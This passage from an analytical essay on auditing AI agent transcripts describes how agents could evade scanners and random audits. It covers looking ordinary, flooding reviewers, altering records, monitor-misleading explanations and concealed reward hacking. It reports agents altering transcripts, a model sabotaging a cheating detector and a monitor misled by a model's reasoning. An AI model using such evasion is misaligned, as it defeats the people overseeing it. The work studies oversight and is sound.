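The result depends heavily on the second scanner catching 80% of the cases that the first missed. If both scanners tend to miss harmful acts that an agent describes as routine maintenance, the second may catch only 10% of those cases. The search would then be worth 10,000 readings, and the lower limit on recall would fall to 25%. The organisation can test the second scanner on planted transcripts that the first failed to flag, but it can't be sure that these resemble the real misses. Reviewers should therefore spend the other 100 readings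 on transcripts that neither scanner flagged.

### Does the known record understate the risk?

A laboratory's list of known incidents, like a pile of flagged transcripts, leaves out whatever went undetected. METR raised this problem in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was about how much misaligned behaviour the company's alignment assessment would detect. The assessment had missed some low-severity cases that METR knew about, so METR thought similar behaviours might remain undetected.

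METR also worried that the model might recognise when it was being evaluated, which could weaken the results. Reading evaluation transcripts at random wouldn't solve that, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will also behave well in a random sample of tests. Reviewers also need a sample from ordinary use.

Comparing two independent searches can give a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose a laboratory lists 30 incidents, and outsiders who search independently find 12, eight of which are on the laboratory's list. The laboratory found eight of the outsiders' 12, so its recall is about 67%, and its 30 incidents suggest a total of about 45. The two searches together found 34, which leaves about 11 that nobody has found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them they catch again.

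This method needs two searches that don't tend to find the same cases. If both mainly find the obvious incidents, they will overlap too much, and the laboratory will overestimate its recall. METR's trace of 100 random messages was a stronger check because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done.

METR has also published a proposal for keeping the public better informed about the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. To judge that risk from a count of incidents, the public would need to know how the company searched for them and how many the search could have missed.

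Outsiders can estimate what the ranking missed only if they see more than the company's own findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, such a review can test the company's reasoning without showing whether its search overlooked anything.

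Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. To estimate what the company has missed, METR would benefit most from permission to draw transcripts at random from a complete list of runs, including those that no scanner flagged. If METR drew 300 and found no misconduct, it could say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the runs contained any that its readers would recognise. Among 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic searched, nearly five million could still contain misconduct.

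## Could a misaligned system game the ranking?

Reading a random sample of transcripts gives a sound estimate of past misconduct whatever the agents were trying to do, as long as the transcripts are genuine. A ranking is easier to distort because it depends on what each transcript contains, and the agent writes much of that. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers or users do not want, could distort the ranking in several ways, most of which can also happen by accident.

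| Route | Ranking rules most exposed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ordinary | Anomaly scores, surprise, coverage | Happened by accident in a real incident; people have imitated it deliberately in a test |
| Giving innocent explanations | AI scanners that read the agent's reasoning, and rankings by harm that use their scores | Shown in a test on a real incident |
| Flooding reviewers with alarms | Anomaly scores and any reading list made up of flags | Accidental overload observed; deliberate flooding only argued |
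| Altering records | Every rule that uses the altered record, including random reading | Observed on a small scale |
| Bias or collusion by an AI ranker | Every ranking that an AI model produces | Bias observed; sabotage of a detector shown in a test; collusion only argued |

### Looking ordinary and flooding reviewers

Misconduct can look ordinary even when the agent hasn't tried to disguise it, such as when an agent copies customer data during a routine backup. Anthropic tested a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product on three of its summer incidents. The classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like a regular hacking exercise, which the classifier was instructed not to block.

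Deliberate imitation is harder to study because successful cases go unnoticed. The closest evidence is the experiment in which a human researcher played a misaligned system and most auditors missed the planted faults. But some harmful acts can't be made to look ordinary, so an agent that has to look ordinary must forgo them. A scanner that checks for the act itself, such as customer data leaving the company, is therefore less vulnerable to imitation than one that measures how unusual the transcript is.

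Agents could also flood reviewers by making harmless transcripts look suspicious. The hypothetical organisation's first scanner flags 10,097 transcripts a week, and reviewers who read 1,000 of them at random find about ten bad ones. If agents produced another 10,000 harmless transcripts that set off the scanner, only 1% of the week's runs, reviewers would find about five by reading the same number. Reviewers can become overloaded without any such plan, as Anthropic's did when checking training environments.

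Grouping similar flags and limiting how many reviewers read from each group would reduce the effect of a flood of flags. But a bad run that resembles the flood would be grouped with it and could go unread, because reviewers would read only a few runs from that group. Reviewers should at least pick runs from each group at random, so that none is certain to be missed.

### Altered records and biased readers

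METR found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack, to fool an automated grader rather than people. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own graders and monitors use (Hochberg 2026, *Fixed or just hidden?*).

If transcripts are false, reading more of them or choosing them at random doesn't help. Reviewers need a second record that the agent can't change. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on cheating by coding agents, kept a record of every action outside the container where the agents worked. The hypothetical organisation could do the same and compare the two records for a random sample of runs. If a command appears in only one record, the run deserves review, however harmless the transcript looks.

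An AI model that ranks the transcripts may also be unreliable. METR's analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and 122 of those agents ran on the same model. Hall and Thompson ask how the investigators could know that one AI was telling them the truth about another. METR's evidence suggests that the model read sympathetically or carelessly rather than planning to protect other agents, but a transcript that an analyst plays down drops in the ranking either way.

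A model can also work against a detector on purpose. Hochberg cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers told models how to cheat, and the models then learned to cheat in coding environments that the company used for training. When researchers asked the main model to write a classifier to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the classifier in 12% of trials. The researchers had set out to produce a misaligned model, so that figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary one would do this. But the experiment does show that learning to cheat on tasks can lead a model to sabotage the tools that look for cheating.

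Collusion would require the ranking model and the agents to favour each other consistently. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that random audits make stable coordination harder, and that auditors should also test agents separately. For triage, the organisation could remove the model's name from each transcript and have another company's model rank a sample again. If the first ranker places its own copies' misconduct much lower than the second does, people should read those transcripts. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence, since they could share a blind spot.

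### How an explanation misled Anthropic's monitor

In September 2026, Anthropic reported testing whether new offline monitors, which read records after the fact, would have caught its incidents from that summer. An AI model looked for sabotage and very reckless actions, and a filter then checked what it flagged. In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its environment was a simulation. The monitor treated this claim as true and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

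The company then removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. Since the actions were the same, the reasoning had kept the monitor from recognizing most of the evidence.

A model can mislead a monitor without intending to deceive it. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of the incidents. It attributes the model's conclusion to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Other instances of Mythos 5 that saw the tool results one at a time, without the history of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. It is still unclear what the model believed. When researchers edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence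 was unambiguous. But a monitor that accepts a sincere mistake would also accept a lie with the same wording.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would be a mistake. The monitor would also have caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model described the harm it had done in its reasoning. Its tool calls and their results raised no flags. The organisation could run its scanner twice, with and without the reasoning, and count a transcript as flagged if either run flags it. If each run has a 1% false alarm rate, this could produce up to 20,000 false flags a week, so it would need a good second stage.

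The same explanation can also defeat rankings that use the scanner's score. If the scanner accepts that the victims are simulated, it rates the run as harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling skips it. Ranking by harm fails too, because the scanner assigns the transcript a low probability of misconduct and a small loss.

Questioning the agent further may not settle whether it misbehaved. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a blog post about simulated companies, describes an AI auditor that heard the audited model's account before giving a final verdict. The verdict changed to compliant in one in eight cases. Some of those explanations may have been correct, but the organisation should still check any explanation against something other than the agent's word. For example, if an agent claims authorisation for a security test, the organisation should check that the agent is on the security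 team's list.

### What happens when training penalises what reviewers find?

Reviewers' findings are useful for training, most obviously to penalise the conduct they find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

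The use of hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for those terms would have seen what looked like a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

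In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, such talk stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the fall, though it comes from one pair of small runs.

Hochberg's mathematical model explains when a penalty on detected cheating replaces open cheating with concealed cheating. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is impossible. Cheating earns a reward of 1, and the penalty removes that reward whenever the monitor catches it. If *d<sub>O</sub>* and *d<sub>K</sub>* are the chances that the monitor detects open and concealed cheating, and *c* is the cost of concealment, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating when

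$$d_O-d_K>c$$

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating. Cheating takes 0.05 units of effort, concealing it takes another 0.05, and honest work on a solvable task takes 0.3. The table gives the expected reward minus the effort.

| What the agent does | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly on a solvable task | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gives up on an impossible task | 0 | 0 |
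| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cheats in a concealed way | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The penalty works on tasks that the agent knows it can solve, because honest work now earns the most reward. On impossible tasks, the agent switches to concealed cheating. The monitor flags 30% of those runs instead of 90%, so the developers see flagged runs drop by two-thirds although the agent still cheats every time. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to deter it.

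An agent unsure whether a task is possible will conceal its cheating if it sees more than about a one-in-seven chance that the task is impossible. The agent with the leap-year fault had already tried two repairs that failed, so a penalty on special rules might have led it to disguise its rule for 29 February 2028 instead of looking for a third repair.

A model doesn't need to plan ahead to do any of this. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, including cheating that goes undetected. Hochberg compares this to an experiment by Ofria with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria tested how fast they replicated and eliminated those that were faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it ran.

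Hochberg finds two responses that don't always favour concealment. Developers can repair the flaw that lets a system earn reward by cheating. This removes the reward whether or not a monitor notices the cheating, but developers may leave flaws that their monitors don't reveal. They can also reward honest reports that a task is impossible, while checking enough of the reports to discourage false ones.

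An organisation that reviews transcripts should therefore be most careful about turning a scanner's flags into training penalties. For this reason, according to Hochberg, OpenAI doesn't change a sample's reward when its misalignment monitors flag it. This avoids training the model to evade the monitors, but misconduct is still rewarded, so the organisation would still have to fix the task. It should also keep at least one scanner out of training. If flags from the scanner used in training fall much faster than flags from the one kept out, the model may be learning to avoid detection.

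*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a further stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage uses no monitor and no labels, so the model has no particular detector to avoid. Monitorability improved in all three of the paper's models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor. The method could help keep transcripts readable, but informative reasoning can still contain the kind of sincere mistake that misled Anthropic's monitor.

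### Why a fixed cut-off invites conduct just below it

Economists and computer scientists study the choice of what to check as an inspection game, in which one player decides what to inspect and the other decides whether and where to break a rule. If the inspector always checks the same places, the other player breaks the rule somewhere else. The inspector usually does better by choosing at random, but checking more often where a violation would be more tempting.

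In an audit game, the organisation commits to these chances and the other player responds to them. *Audit Games* (Blocki et al., 2013) also lets the organisation choose the punishment, because punishing people also harms the organisation.

Suppose the hypothetical organisation's scanner would score three harmful acts at 0.95, 0.85 and 0.40. If a reviewer reads the transcript, the agent loses 20, in the same units as its gain. Both plans in the table use all 1,000 readings. One has reviewers read every transcript that scores above 0.90, and the other spreads the readings.

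| Score | Transcripts with that score | Gain from the act | Chance of review with the cut-off | Agent's expected result | Chance of review when spread | Agent's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,000 | 10 | 100% | −10 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 6 | 0% | 6 | 30% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 4,000 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 5% | 0 |

If the agent knows the cut-off, its best choice is the act that scores 0.85, which nobody will read about. If the readings are spread out instead, the agent gains nothing from any of the three acts, and a slightly larger loss would make all of them unattractive.

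Spreading reviews down the ranking has a drawback if the agents aren't planning around review, because half of the highest-scoring transcripts would go unread and the misconduct in them would be missed. An organisation that doubts its agents plan this way could use most of its reviews on the top of the list and spread only some below it.

Two later studies apply such games to piles of alerts. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan et al., 2018) considers a database auditor who can't investigate every alert. Its method randomises the order in which the auditor takes up alert types and limits the effort spent on each type, which also makes flooding less effective. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong et al., 2020) trains a defender and an attacker against each other and assumes that the attacker knows how the defender sets priorities. Both methods did better than simpler ways of setting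 priorities against the attackers in their experiments. Real agents may choose less cleverly than those attackers, or may have options that the game leaves out.

Keeping the cut-off secret helps for a while. But a model could learn roughly what raises its score if the scanner is used in its training, and it might predict the score fairly well if the scanner is a copy of itself. It is safer to design the rule as if the agent knows it.

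### When can rare audits deter?

The hypothetical organisation can read only one transcript in a thousand. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) examines whether audits that rare can make an agent behave. In the paper's model, the agent understands the rules and chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much to conceal. The company running the agent commits to random audits and sets the size of the sanction. It can choose a very large sanction because it writes the agent's training objective, whereas a court can't fine people more than they own.

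A simple version has an agent that gains *g* from a violation. A degree of concealment *h* costs it *c<sub>h</sub>* and leaves an audit with a chance *d<sub>h</sub>* of detecting the violation. The agent gains nothing from breaking the rules if the share of runs that the company audits, *a*, satisfies

$$a\;\ge\;\frac{1}{S}\,\max_h\frac{g-c_h}{d_h}$$

where *S* is the sanction. Suppose the gain is 1, and an audit detects an open violation 80% of the time. For a cost of 0.2, the agent can reduce that to 10%. The sanction is the loss of the task's reward, also 1.

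| Share of runs audited | Result of an open violation | Result of a concealed violation | What the agent does | Chance that the company detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.78 | Violates openly | 20% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | Conceals | 5% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.70 | Conceals | 10% |

In one example, doubling the share of runs audited from 25% to 50% cuts the chance of detection from 20% to 5%, because it makes concealment worthwhile for the agent. Even auditing every run doesn't deter the agent, since it can't lose more than the reward. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some agents but can lower the detection rate among those that continue. If confirmed cases fall after review increases, agents may therefore be misbehaving less or hiding it better.

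A larger sanction lowers the share of runs the company must audit, which the formula gives as 8/*S*. With a sanction of 8,000, the company must audit only 0.1% of runs, which would use its whole review budget. If it relied only on its 200 random readings, the sanction would have to be about 40,000.

This works only if some evidence survives. If the agent could erase all evidence by giving up 0.2, *d<sub>h</sub>* would be zero and no sanction or number of audits would be enough. The company would then have to make the agent give up more to erase evidence, or give it less to gain. It could, for instance, give credit for stopping when a task is impossible, though here the credit would have to be at least 0.8.

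The agent must also be unable to find out which runs the company will audit. Suppose finding out lowers its result by 0.1, and it then misbehaves only in the other runs. Its expected result is (1 − *a*) − 0.1, so the company would have to audit at least 90% of runs to deter it. The size of the sanction no longer matters, because the agent never misbehaves in an audited run. Gans and Holden point out that rare audits with severe sanctions are the most vulnerable to this, since an agent that knows which runs will be audited can safely misbehave in almost all of them.

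If an agent learns which runs have been drawn for random reading, the organisation's estimates from that reading are also ruined. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) simulates an agent that knew which runs the auditor had chosen. The agent attempted a violation in 79% of all runs, but the audits put the rate at zero. More audits do not fix this. The organisation should instead choose its 200 transcripts only after the runs are over, when the choice can no longer affect what the agent does. This is easy for weekly reading but harder for reviews that have to approve an action before it happens, because even a short delay might reveal the check to the agent.

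*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* applies a related idea to tests that an agent can't tell apart from real tasks. A misaligned agent may sometimes reveal itself in the test, or it may behave well in the real task in case it is a test. This too is a result about a theoretical model, and it depends on the agent being unable to recognise the tests.

Gans and Holden attribute the failure in the Hugging Face attack to the size of the sanction and the timing of the draw. The agents expected at worst to lose credit for tasks that most of them could not solve anyway, so trying to cheat was never worse than stopping. Some believed that the grader would already disqualify them, so they had nothing more to lose. The agents also assumed that the grading method was fixed in advance, which made it worth investigating. Attempts to alter the evidence of the main violation, however, failed.

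The sanction is the hardest part to carry over to real models. Developers can write a penalty of 8,000 into a training objective, but the model may not learn to weigh a 0.1% chance of it as the theory assumes. Gans and Holden concede that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. Large penalties also magnify the effect of reviewers' mistakes. In Hochberg's model, a fine deters concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than it flags honest work, and reviewers who often confuse the two would punish both.

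### One harmful act or five thousand

Each week the organisation reads 200 of its 989,903 unflagged transcripts at random. A single harmful act that the scanner fails to flag has a 0.02% chance of being in that sample. The readings are therefore very unlikely to catch an agent that saves its misconduct for one valuable opportunity.

If agents commit 5,000 such acts in a week, the chance that reviewers open at least one is

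$$1-\left(1-\frac{200}{989{,}903}\right)^{5{,}000}\approx 64\%$$

If reviewers recognise only 70% of the misconduct they read, they have about a 51% chance of recognising at least one case in a week. Over four such weeks, the chance would be about 94%. Copies of the same model tend to share habits, so once the organisation confirms one case, it knows what to look for in the other copies.

Random reading can deter misbehaviour that occurs in many runs reasonably well, but it is a poor deterrent to a single act. The organisation therefore needs other ways to make rare, serious acts difficult, such as blocking dangerous actions during a run. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which block such actions, reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.

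### Do current systems plan around review?

Much of this may seem premature, since an agent that doesn't think about reviewers can't plan around them. Some evidence supports that view. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did try to alter their records, but they discussed their plans openly in those same records. METR saw little interest in disguising their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read it. Zhu and colleagues got a real model to exploit a visible audit notice only when planted text told it to, and they did not show that a model would do so without being told to.

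In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. A model that can't keep a plan out of its reasoning will have trouble hiding the plan from a scanner that reads that reasoning.

But models do consider what a grader will check. In the experiment on coding agents, a third of those that cheated considered whether they would get caught. Late in Mythos 5's training, the model argued its way around a constraint in about 2% of episodes. Anthropic examined such episodes and found that in 42% of them, or just under 1% of all episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. When researchers told Mythos 5 that no outside observer would see its answer, it was also more willing to admit that it might have caused harm.

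Those cases mostly concern automatic grading. They don't show a deployed model working out which transcripts people read and changing its behavior to avoid review. The objection seems right so far on that narrower point, though a model that did this well would be hard to catch. The objection also applies only to ways of avoiding review that require planning. The penalty in Google's training run made shortcuts harder to notice, and the explanation in the PyPI incident misled a monitor, but there is no evidence in either case that a model set out to fool a reviewer.

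Written reasoning is also becoming less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Better base models can also do more without writing their reasoning down. The researchers call their two measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor in this way as models become more intelligent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

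Developers may also notice such a change late. Cheng points out that when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew it had strong control over its written reasoning, because the benchmark for measuring this did not yet exist. The hypothetical organisation could check for this itself by giving agents the same tasks with and without a notice that a person will read the transcript. If misconduct falls with the notice, the agents are responding to the prospect of review, and the organisation should stop assuming that unread runs resemble the ones it reads.
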